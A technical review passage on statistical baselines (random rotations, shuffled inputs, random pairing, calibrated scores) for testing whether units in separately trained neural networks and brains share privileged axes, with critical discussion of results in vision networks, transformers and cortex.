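$$\tilde{x}_k=\sum_{i}Q_{ik}\,x_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x_i^\top\tilde{x}_k=Q_{ik}.$$

The correlation table is therefore the rotation matrix itself. Each column of a random rotation is a random direction whose N squared entries add up to 1, so a typical entry has a size of $1/\sqrt N$. For large N the entries are nearly normal and only weakly dependent on each other. The same argument as before then gives

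$$s_{\text{rotated}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{N}}.$$

For 512 units this is 0.16 at leading order, and between 0.12 and 0.13 after the same finite-size correction. The formula doesn't include the number of inputs. If the networks' units were noisy copies of each other, with each pair correlated at r, every entry in the table would be multiplied by r, and so would the rotated score.

Real units are correlated, which can raise the rotated score a great deal. Correlated units concentrate a layer's variance in relatively few directions, and every random axis picks up those same directions. Write $c_{ij}$ for the correlation between units i and j of the same layer. A random axis then has an average squared correlation of roughly 1/D with the layer's units, where

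$$D=\frac{N^2}{\sum_{i,j}c_{ij}^2}.$$

D, an effective number of dimensions, is N when the units are uncorrelated and 1 when they are all identical. Replacing N with D in the denominator gives an approximate upper limit on the rotated score of $\sqrt{2\ln N/D}$. For 512 units, that limit is 0.16 when D = 512 and 0.50 when D = 50, so a rotated score well above 0.16 does not indicate a faulty rotation. Because D differs from layer to layer, each layer needs its own baseline.

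Scoring on held-out inputs reduces the chance score of shuffled layers to about zero, because accidental correlations don't recur there. Rotated layers still score above zero, because each rotated axis contains a little of every original unit and more of a few, and this mixture stays the same on new inputs.

### Which claim each baseline tests

| What the researchers randomise | What stays the same | What a score above the baseline supports |
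|---|---|---|
| Order of the inputs in one network | Each network's own responses | The layers are related in some way |
| Axes of one network | All distances between inputs | The units agree better than random axes with the same geometry |
| Weights of both networks | Architecture and inputs | Training adds to the agreement |
| Choice of partners | Both networks | Units have specific partners |
| Labels of the units | Everything the score depends on | Nothing |

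Shuffling the inputs gives a baseline that is easy to beat. Two image classifiers would beat it even if they shared only a tendency to respond more strongly to high-contrast photographs, and so would a network and a rotated copy of itself. A significant result therefore rules out coincidence but doesn't show that the two networks' unit axes align.

Randomly rotating one network's representation tests for shared axes, because rotation changes the axes but leaves the geometry unchanged. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, the native basis is equivalent to a random rotation, so it should score no higher than other rotations on average.

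Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, turned this baseline into a measure for single neurons. They trained nothing themselves but used GPT-2 models that differ only in their random seed. For each neuron i in one model, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in another model m, and subtracted the highest correlation it reached with any axis of a rotated version of that model. Averaging over a set of models gives the neuron's excess correlation:

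$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\Big(\max_{j}\rho_{ij}^{\,m}-\max_{j}\bar\rho_{ij}^{\,m}\Big),$$

where the bar marks correlations with the rotated axes. They call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5, and they acknowledge that no principle fixes this threshold. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) computes the same quantity at successive points in training, with a new rotated baseline each time. That matters because the geometry of a layer, and with it the rotated score, changes as the network learns.

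Gurnee and colleagues filled their random matrix with independent normal numbers, so it is only approximately a rotation. A large matrix of this kind stretches some directions and nearly flattens others, which changes distances. This matters little for a score that takes one neuron at a time, because each new axis still points in a uniformly random direction and correlation ignores its length. For one-to-one matching of whole layers, a true rotation is better because the claim being tested is about layers with the same geometry.

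Untrained networks have the same architecture as the trained ones, but their weights are still at their random starting values. Scores from untrained networks show how much agreement comes from the architecture and inputs alone. For example, an untrained convolutional layer still responds to edges and contrast. Kapoor and colleagues used this baseline for all three of their scores.

Training changes how strongly the units within a layer correlate, which affects both the native and rotated scores, so a higher score for trained networks does not by itself mean that training aligned the axes. A cleaner test compares the native score minus the rotated score after training with the same difference before training. De Varda and colleagues make this comparison for language models, starting from step 0 of training.

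Random pairing gives each unit an arbitrary partner without changing either network. For layers of equal size, its expected score is the average correlation over all pairs of units across the two layers. If the chosen partners score no higher than arbitrary ones, the matching has found no unit-by-unit correspondence. The comparison has to use held-out inputs because the best pairing always scores at least as high as the average one on the inputs used to choose it.

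This test is also too easy to pass on its own. When a network is matched with its rotated copy, the table is a random rotation matrix. Its entries average about zero, but the best pairing scores at least 0.12 for 512 units, so the rotated axes have weak preferred partners. A claim about matching units therefore needs both the rotation baseline and random pairing.

In a permutation test, it is an easy mistake to shuffle the columns of Y, which are its units, instead of the rows. Let R be a random reordering of the units. The score of the reordered layer is the maximum over all pairings YRP, where P is a permutation. As P runs through every permutation, so does RP, so the maximum is unchanged and every draw equals the observed score.

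### Carrying out the test

The most important rule is to redo the matching for every draw. If a researcher finds the best pairing once and keeps it while shuffling the inputs, the shuffled scores average zero because the pairing was not optimized for the shuffled data. With 512 units and 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers would score about 0.09 on the inputs used to find the pairing, which would look highly significant against a baseline of zero.

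For a rotation baseline, a full test on one pair of layers goes as follows.

1. Compute the observed score in the native basis, choosing the pairing on one set of inputs and scoring it on another.
2. Draw a random rotation. Kapoor and colleagues use the QR decomposition, which splits a matrix of random normal numbers into an orthogonal matrix and a triangular one. All orthogonal matrices are equally likely if the triangular matrix has a positive diagonal.
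3. Rotate one network's responses, rescale each new column to length 1, choose a new pairing on the same fitting inputs, and score it on the same held-out inputs.
4. Repeat K times and count the draws, b, that score at least as high as the observed score.

The p-value is then

$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+K}.$$

Researchers must also choose whether to rotate the raw responses or responses scaled to equal variance. With raw responses, a few units with large variance can dominate every new axis, which raises the rotated score. Both choices are defensible, but they give different baselines because each rotation preserves the distances between the responses it is applied to.

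The 1 in the numerator counts the observed score as one of the draws, because if the null hypothesis is true, each of the K + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that much software reports b/K instead, which understates the p-value by about 1/K and can make it exactly zero. Enumerating all orderings could never give zero, so a random subset shouldn't either. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the added 1 is exact when the draws are all distinct and exclude the original ordering. With 1,000 inputs there are 1,000! orderings, so repeats are not a practical concern.

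The formula also limits how small the p-value can be. The minimum is 0.01 with 99 draws and 0.001 with 999, so a reported "p < 0.001" from 200 rotations is a mistake.

### Putting the choice of layer inside the null

Searching for matching units already raises the score expected by chance, and reporting only the best match among all pairs of layers raises it again. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the expected maximum over L pairs of layers can exceed the average by an amount of order $\sqrt{\log L}$ times the spread of the individual scores. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so they can look more alike by chance alone.

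They correct for this by applying the same selection to every draw. For each draw, they shuffle the inputs of one network, using the same shuffle for all its layers, compute the whole table of layer-by-layer scores, and record its maximum. They then compare the observed maximum with these maxima. Testing every pair of layers separately and reporting the best result is not enough, because in their simulations with unrelated layers, that procedure still gave higher scores to deeper networks. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same procedure, including the shared shuffle and the maximum.

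The rule covers any choice made after seeing the scores. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, matched 1,854 objects between human similarity judgements and image networks without telling the algorithm which object was which. One of their measures was the highest share of correct matches among 500 runs. To find its chance level, they generated 500 random matchings, kept the best, and repeated this 1,000 times. A single random matching gets one object right on average, while the best of 500 gets about five.

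The layer with the highest raw matching score may not be the one where the native axes do best relative to random ones. Layers with strongly correlated units have high rotated scores, so they tend to have high native scores as well.

A rotation baseline usually applies a different random rotation to each layer because the layers have different axes. But in a transformer's residual stream, all layers write to the same coordinates, so applying one rotation to all of them keeps the relation between layers intact.

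### Inputs that are not interchangeable

Shuffling assumes that the inputs could have come in any order. Responses to a film break this assumption because one second resembles the next. Two slowly drifting signals can correlate strongly by chance, just as two unrelated prices can both rise for a decade. Shuffling the time points removes the drift, so the shuffled scores are too low and the observed score looks too impressive.

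A circular shift avoids this. The researcher shifts one network's responses by some number of time points and moves the part that runs past the end to the beginning. Each series keeps its own drift, apart from one break at the join, but no longer lines up with the other. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* uses this null for features matched across models on a television series, and reports P = 1/12,045, which is the value the formula gives when none of 12,044 shifts does as well as the true alignment. Very small shifts are best left out because they barely change the alignment.

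Gröger and colleagues note that their guarantees require restricted shuffles when samples come in clusters. Sentences from the same passage share a topic, so a shuffle should move whole passages. The positions in an image are also related, so a researcher who treats each position of a convolutional layer as a separate sample should shuffle whole images. For the same reason, M in the chance formula should be closer to the number of images than to the number of positions. De Varda and colleagues likewise keep passages whole when they divide sentences into fitting and held-out sets to score matches with brain data.

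### The calibrated score

A p-value shows whether a score exceeds chance but not by how much. Gröger and colleagues define a score that starts from the chance level instead of from zero. Let τ be the critical value, the score at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$ when the K null scores and the observed one are sorted from lowest to highest. Here α is the accepted rate of false alarms, usually 0.05. The calibrated score is

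$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right),$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, which is 1 for correlations. With 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st of the 201 scores.

Suppose two pairs of layers both have a raw score of 0.30. If τ is 0.12 for one pair, its calibrated score is 0.18/0.88 = 0.20. If τ is 0.25 for the other, perhaps because the researchers used fewer inputs, its calibrated score is 0.05/0.75 = 0.07. A score at or below τ becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1.

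Gröger and colleagues developed the calibration method for subspace and nearest-neighbour measures. They used it to re-examine a claim that image and language models become more alike as they grow more capable. The correlation between the language model's capability and its linear CKA with the image model fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it. The correlation for a nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85.

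Layer width affects the chance level of matching scores much less than that of CKA. For two layers of N units with unrelated random responses to M inputs, linear CKA is roughly N/(N + M). With 1,000 inputs, it rises from 0.34 for layers of 512 units to 0.80 for layers of 4,096, while the leading-order chance level of the matching score rises only from 0.11 to 0.13. Calibrating matching scores against chance still helps when studies use different numbers of inputs or when units are sparse.

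What a calibrated score means depends on the null used to set τ. Gröger and colleagues shuffle inputs, so a positive value means that the layers are related. To measure how well the axes agree, one can instead take τ from random rotations. A positive value then means that the native axes score higher than almost all random ones.

### Turning the axes gradually

Khosla and Williams also look at what happens between the native basis and a random one. They draw a random rotation Q and compute

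$$Q^{\alpha}=\exp(\alpha\log Q),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1,$$

where exp and log are the matrix exponential and logarithm. (This α is unrelated to the false-alarm rate.) Any rotation of a high-dimensional space consists of separate turns in planes at right angles to one another. If Q turns the kth plane by an angle $\theta_k$, then $Q^\alpha$ turns it by $\alpha\theta_k$. At α = 0 the axes are the native ones, and at α = 1 they are fully random. The method needs a rotation without a reflection, because one cannot turn axes gradually into their mirror image.

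De Varda and colleagues compute the same path with a Schur decomposition, which splits Q into these planes directly. They average over ten random rotations and evaluate each at 11 values of α.

If two layers had identical, uncorrelated units, the curve would have a simple shape. The correlation between a unit and its partially rotated version is the average of $\cos(\alpha\theta_k)$ over the planes. The angles of a large random rotation are spread evenly from −180 to 180 degrees, which gives

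$$\frac{\sin(\pi\alpha)}{\pi\alpha}.$$

This is 0.90 at α = 0.25, 0.64 at α = 0.5 and 0.30 at α = 0.75. Near α = 0.9 it drops below the rotated score for 512 units, and the matching starts to pair units with other partners. A curve that falls steadily from α = 0 therefore fits the hypothesis of shared axes, while a flat curve fits the arbitrary basis hypothesis.

The curve is a useful illustration, but its 11 points are not separate tests. De Varda and colleagues check whether each curve declines by ranking its points, then combine the results across models into p-values as small as 10⁻⁶⁰. Ranking treats the points as interchangeable under the null hypothesis, but they lie on a smooth path, which will often drift steadily up or down by chance. De Varda and colleagues also report a more trustworthy comparison between the two ends of the curve, with one difference for each pair of networks.

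### The best possible rotation as a ceiling

Random rotations give a lower reference point, and de Varda and colleagues get an upper one by searching for the rotation Q* that maximizes the matching score. They write the rotation as the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix S ($S^\top=-S$). Every such matrix gives a valid rotation, so an ordinary gradient method can adjust the entries of S freely. The search starts at S = 0, which corresponds to the native basis. They fit the rotation on one set of inputs, use a second to decide when to stop, and score the result on a third.

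Q* maximises the matching score, whereas the Procrustes rotation minimises the total squared distance. De Varda and colleagues use semi-matching, so several target units can be matched to the same well-placed axis.

Native axes will nearly always score below this ceiling. The search has the other network's responses to aim at, and training had no such target. So the existence of a gap says little, while its size shows how much agreement the native axes leave unused. One way to express this is the fraction

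$$\frac{s_{\text{native}}-s_{\text{rotated}}}{s_{\text{best}}-s_{\text{rotated}}}.$$

If the native score is 0.30, the rotated score 0.25 and the best score 0.65, the native axes gain 0.05 over the rotated score out of a possible 0.40, a fraction of 0.125. This fraction may be too high, because a gradient search can stop at a local optimum and underestimate the best score.

### Why a p-value is not enough

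In wide layers, even a trivial advantage over rotation will be statistically significant, because the score averages over hundreds of pairs and so hardly changes from one random rotation to the next. For 512 uncorrelated units, the spread that Lifshits and Tadevosian derive for greedy pairing implies a standard deviation of about 0.0007. If the rotated scores averaged 0.125, a native score of 0.128 would exceed practically all of them, but the difference is too small to count as matching units. Reports should therefore give the native score, the rotated score and, if possible, the ceiling alongside the p-value.

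Using more rotations does not increase the number of networks sampled. Rotating one pair of networks ten thousand times can establish precisely that those two share axes to some degree, but it does not show whether another pair would. A claim about the general effect of training needs many separately trained networks, with one difference between native and rotated scores for each pair.

De Varda and colleagues average over rotations and layers, then treat each model as one observation. With 12 models, the smallest p-value an exact two-sided signed-rank test can give is 2/2¹², or about 0.0005, however many rotations they run. The model is the right unit of analysis, but their comparisons between language models all use the same reference model, Pythia-160M, so an oddity in it would affect every pair. The same problem arises when researchers train five networks and compare all ten pairs, because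 each network is in four pairs.

### From beating rotation to matching units

Researchers usually want to conclude that individual units in one network have counterparts in the other. When the native score is higher than nearly all the rotated scores, they argue that the advantage must come from the axes, because a rotation keeps the geometry and changes only the axes. They then reason that native axes can have an advantage only if particular units in one network correspond to particular units in the other.

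The statement about the scores is a measurement, and the procedure above makes it reliable. A simple example shows that an advantage does not require particular partners.

Let every unit in both networks consist of one shared signal g plus private noise:

$$x_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,g+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_i,\qquad y_j=\sqrt{\rho}\,g+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,f_j.$$

The signal g could be image contrast or sentence length, for example. The signal and all the noise terms have mean 0 and length 1 and are uncorrelated with one another, so every unit of X correlates at exactly ρ with every unit of Y. No unit matches any one unit in the other network better than the rest, and the permutation score is ρ for every pairing.

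Now rotate X. Each new axis is

$$\tilde{x}_k=\sqrt{\rho}\,a_k\,g+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\tilde{e}_k,\qquad a_k=\sum_i Q_{ik},$$

where the rotated noise terms $\tilde e_k$ are again uncorrelated and of length 1. In the native basis, every unit contains the signal with the same weight and the same sign. After the rotation, the weights $a_k$ are close to a standard normal distribution, so about half of them are negative. The correlation between the new axis and any unit of Y is

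$$\frac{\rho\,a_k}{\sqrt{\rho\,a_k^2+1-\rho}}.$$

Positive and negative values cancel, so the signed score falls to about zero. With ρ = 0.25 and 512 units, the native score is 0.25, while the rotated scores have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.01. The native score is about 25 standard deviations above the rotated mean, even though the units don't correspond at all.

| Score, with ρ = 0.25 and 512 units | Native axes | Rotated axes |
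|---|---|---|
| Best pairing, signed correlation | 0.25 | about 0 |
| Random pairing, signed correlation | 0.25 | about 0 |
| Best pairing, absolute correlation | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Semi-matching, each unit of Y picks an axis of X | 0.25 | about 0.43 |

In the native basis, units score no higher with their best partners than with randomly chosen ones, so there is no sign that they have specific partners.

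Using absolute correlation, which ignores sign, raises the rotated score from about 0 to 0.19, so most of the drop was due to scrambled signs. The score does not recover fully because the signal is spread equally across the native axes but unequally across the rotated ones, and an uneven distribution gives a lower average correlation. The native basis would still beat nearly every rotation, so switching to absolute correlation is not a complete safeguard.

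Under semi-matching, the score instead rises to about 0.43, because each unit of Y may choose any axis of X and all of them choose the rotated axis that happens to contain the most signal. De Varda and colleagues use this kind of matching with absolute correlation, so a single shared signal would bias the result against their finding of privileged axes. The effect of signals that enter the units unevenly is harder to predict. The researchers left out the first token of each sentence, and the last if it was punctuation or a special token, because in most models responses to these tokens were orders of magnitude larger than responses to others and had inflated the results.

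A score can also beat the random-pairing baseline when only groups of units correspond. Suppose half the units in each network carry one signal and the other half carry another. The best pairing matches units that carry the same signal, and it scores higher than both the rotation and random-pairing baselines. But each unit has many equally good partners, so the match is between groups. Researchers can test for this by swapping partners only within groups of similar units, again on held-out inputs. If the swaps don't lower the score, the correspondence is no finer than the groups. Removing the layer's main shared signals from every unit before matching addresses the same concern.

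### What else a rotation changes

Rotating a layer preserves the distances between its responses to different inputs, but the rotated axes differ from the native units in the distribution of their responses as well as in their tuning. Units after a ReLU are never negative, and many are zero for most inputs. A rotated axis sums hundreds of these units with positive and negative weights, so its values take both signs, are almost never exactly zero, and have a distribution closer to a bell curve.

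This can produce a false positive when researchers score the match on the same inputs they used to fit it. In the example of unrelated units that are each active on 5 of 1,000 inputs, the native score was at least 0.2 by chance. After a rotation, the accidental correlations follow a bell curve again and the score drops to about 0.09. The native basis therefore scores higher than the rotated one even though the two networks have nothing in common. Scoring on held-out inputs removes this artefact because both scores then fall to about zero.

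Even when units really do correspond, the shape of their response distribution affects how far their scores exceed the rotation baseline. A unit that is active on only 5% of inputs can correlate perfectly with a copy of itself, but it cannot correlate at more than 0.47 with anything that follows a bell curve. Rotation therefore lowers the correlations of sparse units more than those of units whose responses already follow a bell curve. Gurnee and colleagues found that their universal neurons were strongly skewed and seldom active, while the inputs to the activation function of other neurons were close to a bell curve. Sparse neurons may be more likely to recur across networks, but their scores can also exceed this baseline by a larger margin.

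The rotation has no perfect substitute. Rotating the responses before the ReLU and applying the ReLU afterwards would keep them non-negative. But it would also change the distances between inputs, so a difference in scores could again come from the geometry instead of the axes.

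## Results in vision networks and visual cortex

The earliest rotation tests used small image classifiers. Khosla and Williams compared two convolutional designs, ResNet20 and VGG16, trained on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which contain small photographs labelled with 10 and 100 object categories. In an early layer and a late one, they gradually rotated one network's axes from the native basis to a random one and computed the soft-matching score along the way.

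When both networks were ResNet20s trained on CIFAR10 from different random starts, the score was highest in the native basis and fell steadily as the axes were rotated. The same happened with a ResNet20 and a VGG16, and when one network was trained on CIFAR10 and the other on CIFAR100. This result is more informative for the late layers, since researchers already knew that first layers tend to develop edge detectors. Khosla and Williams conclude that the networks converge on similar bases, "though obviously not identical" ones.

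The change of dataset was small, because both CIFAR sets consist of 32-by-32-pixel photographs from the same larger collection. Khosla and Williams also matched on signed correlation and compared the native basis only with rotated ones. A signal that enters every unit with the same sign, such as overall contrast, could therefore produce a falling curve even if no unit corresponded to a particular unit in the other network.

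### Larger classifiers

Kapoor and colleagues ran the test on every convolutional layer of the four classifiers whose permutation, Procrustes and regression scores they had compared. They rotated the responses of one network in each pair and recomputed the permutation score. The ranges below run from the lowest layer to the highest.

| Network | Training images | Native score | Rotated score | Native gain over rotated |
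|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.202–0.721 | 0.154–0.581 | 10% to 202% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.225–0.791 | 0.143–0.739 | 3% to 181% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 0.288–0.746 | 0.181–0.599 | 22% to 81% |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | 0.292–0.799 | 0.171–0.562 | 42% to 90% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR100 | 0.247–0.752 | 0.215–0.689 | 6% to 51% |
| ResNet50 | CIFAR100 | 0.254–0.828 | 0.242–0.828 | −3% to 35% |
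| VGG16 | CIFAR100 | 0.277–0.769 | 0.239–0.661 | 6% to 64% |
| VGG19 | CIFAR100 | 0.273–0.758 | 0.231–0.684 | 2% to 35% |

Kapoor and colleagues describe the ResNet18 result as a drop of about 10% to 202%. These percentages must be relative to the rotated score, because a positive score cannot lose more than 100% of its value without going negative. A 202% drop means that the native score was about three times the rotated one. Relative to the native score, the drops range from about 9% to 67%.

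The lowest native score and the lowest rotated score may come from different layers, so subtracting one column from the other doesn't give the gain for any one layer. The ranges still show that the largest gain in ResNet18 was in a fairly well-matched layer. No rotated score was below 0.154, so a layer that scored three times as high in its native basis must have had a native score of at least 0.46. The high percentage therefore doesn't come from dividing by a tiny number.

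One ResNet50 layer still scored 0.739 after a random rotation. If its units were uncorrelated, the rotated score would be at most 0.36 for a layer with 64 channels, and lower for wider layers. By the approximate formula for correlated units, a score of 0.739 implies an effective dimension of at most about 15 if the layer has 64 channels, or about 28 if it has 2,048, the most in the network. Alternatively, a few units with very large responses may dominate every rotated axis. In such a layer, the permutation score is high in almost any basis, so a high score is weak evidence that units correspond.

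### What stands behind "exceed chance"

The study's abstract states that permutation scores "significantly exceed chance", but Kapoor and colleagues describe no significance test for the native and rotated scores. The error bars on their main results show the spread over five cross-validation folds. The evidence for the claim is the size and consistency of the differences in the table, and a comparison with untrained networks.

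A single random rotation is probably enough for most layers. Rotated scores for wide layers hardly vary from one random rotation to the next, and a gain of 40% or more is far outside that variation. Scoring on held-out images also removes accidental matches. But a gain of 2% or 3% in a layer with few effective dimensions could depend on which rotation the researchers drew, and checking this would require repeated rotations of the same layer.

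Generalising to other networks is harder because the study trained only one pair of networks for each design and dataset. The layers within a pair share two training runs, so they are not independent observations. Even if all four ImageNet pairs favour the native basis, a one-sided sign test can't give a p-value below 1/16.

The shared-signal problem also applies here, because these scores use signed correlation. If the only thing the units shared were one signal, entering each equally, rotation would reduce the score to about zero. The rotated scores in the table are all at least 0.143, so a single common signal cannot account for all the agreement. It could still account for part of the native advantage, and a random-pairing baseline would measure how much.

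### The weaker results on CIFAR100

The gains were smaller on CIFAR100 in all four designs. In one ResNet50 layer, the native score was 3.38% lower than the rotated one, although Kapoor and colleagues write that alignment consistently decreases after rotation. The general pattern still holds, since this is one small reversal among many layers, but the native advantage can vanish in some layers of a convolutional network.

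The gains are smaller for networks trained on CIFAR100 because their rotated scores are higher. In ResNet18, for example, the best layer after rotation scored 0.689 on CIFAR100 and 0.581 on ImageNet. The native ranges are close to those for ImageNet, and slightly higher for both ResNets, so they don't suggest that networks trained on CIFAR100 have less similar units.

Rotated scores rise when a layer's units are strongly correlated with each other, so the networks trained on CIFAR100 may represent fewer independent signals. CIFAR100's small photographs and 100 categories presumably require less variety than ImageNet does. Kapoor and colleagues did not measure the correlations within layers, so this explanation is a guess.

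### Networks trained without labels, and untrained networks

Shared category labels might push two classifiers towards the same units. To test this, Kapoor and colleagues trained two ResNet50s on ImageNet without labels for 50 epochs. They used Momentum Contrast, a method that teaches a network to represent two altered versions of one photograph similarly and other photographs differently.

In the network trained without labels, rotation reduced the mean permutation score across layers by 14.87%. Training with labels is therefore not necessary for the original basis to score higher than a rotated one. It is unclear whether labels increase the difference, because the published figures for the ResNet50 trained with labels give only the highest and lowest values across layers, not the mean.

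Untrained networks had lower permutation scores than trained ones in all four classifier designs, with the largest differences in deep layers. The architecture and the images alone are therefore unlikely to produce the high scores. However, the published rotation test covers only trained networks, so comparing trained and untrained scores doesn't show whether training aligned the axes.

### No native advantage in vision transformers

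Kapoor and colleagues got a different result when they applied the same rotation test to vision transformers. They compared the class token at each layer in pairs of ViT-B/16 models trained from different random starts. The permutation score stayed about the same after rotation, both for models trained on ImageNet and for those trained on CIFAR100. They call the native and rotated scores statistically indistinguishable, again without naming a statistical test, and conclude that separate training runs do not share a common basis.

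The absence of a native advantage here deserves as much weight as the positive results. The same team used the same score and the same kind of rotation on models trained on the same images, and the method can detect a native advantage when there is a large one. This result also rules out the general claim that any network trained on natural images will develop the same axes.

However, this result covers only the class token in the residual stream, whose axes the architecture doesn't privilege. The MLP neurons, which do have privileged axes, remain untested.

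Training length could also matter. The transformers trained for 25 epochs and the convolutional classifiers on ImageNet for 80, so agreement that develops slowly may not have had time to appear. A comparison of a few models could also miss a difference of one or two hundredths.

### The best-matched units

In a convolutional layer, the average native score mixes units that have close counterparts with units that have none. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla used partial soft matching to test whether rotation still matters when only the best-matched part of a layer counts. They compared two ResNet-18 classifiers trained on ImageNet from different random starts, varying the fraction of weight that the transport plan had to match and computing the score at each fraction with both native and randomly rotated axes.

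Rotation lowered the score at every fraction and in every convolutional layer. The comparison is fair because the matching could also keep the rotated network's best-matched axes and leave out the rest. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla argue that the advantage of the native axes therefore reflects convergence at the level of single units, rather than being merely an artefact of analysing many units together.

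The test is less demanding than it may sound, because one would expect the best-matched units to show the native advantage. If half the units in a layer of 512 uncorrelated units had identical copies in the other network and the rest had no counterpart, the score would be 1 for the best-matched half and 0.5 for the whole layer. A random rotation would push both scores below 0.15. Rotation would lower the score at every fraction, even though half the units share nothing with the other network. Testing the remaining units separately would show how far through a layer the agreement extends.

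For the best-matched units, nearly identical preferred images are stronger evidence than the rotation test, because a common signal such as contrast would not easily explain the similarity.

### Evidence against a single shared basis

Brown and colleagues started from research on merging networks. If two networks have the same units in a different order, reordering one network's units to match the other's and averaging their weights should produce a working network. Earlier researchers had found that this works better for wider networks. On CIFAR10, wide networks lost less than 2% accuracy when merged this way, although the loss on ImageNet remained large. One explanation is that wide networks converge on the same units.

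Brown and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet20s on CIFAR10 at widths up to 32 times the standard one. For each pair, they measured how well the units matched under the best one-to-one pairing, averaged over all layers. The loss from merging fell as the networks got wider, as expected, but the unit-matching score stayed nearly constant and well below 1, so a closer match between units doesn't explain why wide networks are easier to merge.

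In two further experiments, merging also improved with width when the networks were averaged without reordering their units, and even when a trained network was averaged with a random one whose weights were of similar size. These results suggest that wide networks tolerate noise better, so each can keep working despite the disturbance from the other's weights.

Successful merging after reordering is only indirect evidence that two networks have the same units, and it can mislead, because a direct measurement shows that the units differ.

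Brown and colleagues also found that two untrained networks matched each other better than two trained networks did, except at the narrowest widths. They take this as evidence against convergent learning at the level of units. Kapoor and colleagues instead found higher permutation scores after training.

The two studies may disagree partly because of how they averaged. Kapoor and colleagues saw the largest gains from training in deep layers. In some early layers, training barely changed the Procrustes score or reduced it. Brown and colleagues averaged over all layers of a fairly shallow network, which gives early layers more weight. The studies also used different images, architectures and widths.

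Two untrained networks could also score highly without having matching units. If the units in both mostly track a few properties of the image, such as brightness, many units in one will correlate with many in the other. Training would make the units more varied, which could lower the score even as some units gain real counterparts in the other network. Comparing native with rotated scores before and after training would separate these effects, but neither study reports that comparison for image networks.

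### Axes that matter without recurring

Brown and colleagues took a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR10, rotated and froze a layer, then retrained the rest. They did this for its layers one after another. The experiment supports a different claim, that a network's own axes matter to its performance.

The error grew with each rotated layer. The increase was about as large as if those layers had been left at their random starting weights, so rotation removed roughly all the benefit of training them. Rotating and freezing a single layer also raised the error, more so for later layers. The effect was relatively small in the first few layers, which fits earlier findings that random early layers only slightly reduce an image network's accuracy.

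Brown and colleagues, who conclude that more than one basis works, use different reference points from the studies that claim a convergent basis, so the two conclusions may only seem to conflict. Khosla and Williams, and Kapoor and colleagues, test whether native axes match better than random ones. Brown and colleagues test whether the match is close to perfect and whether it is better than the match between untrained networks.

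Native scores are between 0.2 and 0.8, and most are above their rotated baselines, which is consistent with both conclusions. Units match across networks better than arbitrary axes would, but much less closely than they would in identical copies. The evidence conflicts only on untrained networks.

Brown and colleagues also trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a second, froze them, and trained the rest of the second network from a new random start. Freezing just two blocks substantially raised the unit-matching score between the two networks' later layers. They saw this effect in ConvNeXt, a convolutional design, on CIFAR10 and in vision transformers on ImageNet.

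They also attached the later layers of one ConvNeXt network directly to the early layers of another, without an adapter. The combined networks made fewer errors when the two networks shared frozen blocks. The transformer result is notable because vision transformers trained entirely separately showed no agreement on axes. Their axes may be largely arbitrary from one run to the next, but the later blocks tend to keep the basis set by the early ones.

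### Shared axes in brains and networks

The broadest study of privileged axes in perception is by Khosla and colleagues, who published it in full in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. They used several types of neural data from different brain systems, and convolutional networks trained on natural sensory inputs.

They used semi-matching on absolute correlation, scored on held-out inputs, which de Varda and colleagues later adopted for language models. They also rotated one system's axes gradually, as Khosla and Williams had done.

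Native axes matched reliably better than randomly rotated ones in both vision and hearing. This held between individual people, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense. Khosla and colleagues also report that the native axes have practical advantages, such as fewer active neurons and shorter downstream wiring.

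With semi-matching, this result is harder to dismiss as a side effect of one shared signal, because such a signal should raise the rotated score above the native one.

*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* cites selective responses to faces, places and food as examples of privileged axes. It points out that networks also develop units selective for particular classes, although these classes have no biological importance to a network. Such units can therefore recur without an evolved interest in faces or food.

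In Khosla and colleagues' study, the native axes also came fairly close to the best that any rotation could achieve. De Varda and colleagues describe the native basis in perceptual cortex and convolutional networks as much closer to the optimum than it is in language models. By this measure, the axes in vision are closer to being shared than to being arbitrary.

This closeness needs some caution in the brain data, because noise and a limited number of stimuli make the best rotation hard to learn. This lowers the ceiling and makes the native axes look better by comparison. De Varda and colleagues found a smaller gap when matching language models to brain responses than to other models, as one would expect if noise contributes. Recording noise can't explain the closeness in convolutional networks, because researchers can measure their responses exactly.

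Khosla co-authored all of these studies from 2023 to 2026 that found a native advantage in vision. The most negative assessment for convolutional networks comes from Brown and colleagues, none of whom worked on those studies. A replication by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence than another positive result from Khosla and collaborators.

### Does comparing two brains require a rotation?

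Many neuroscientists use hyperalignment before comparing brain responses between people. It finds a rotation for each person that brings their responses to the same images into a common space. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) describes this step as necessary for a meaningful comparison of population activity between people.

This may seem to contradict Kapoor and colleagues' finding that soft matching aligns people's voxels nearly as well as a rotation does. Part of the explanation is that voxels have no common order across people, just as units have none across networks, so comparing them requires a way to relate them, which matching provides.

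The aims also differ. An average correlation over voxels mostly reflects the strong patterns of activity, whereas the 2024 study looked for shared patterns over several orders of magnitude of variance, down to very weak ones. A pairing of voxels could capture the strong patterns well but misalign the weak ones. A rotation would then still be useful, even if voxels broadly correspond.

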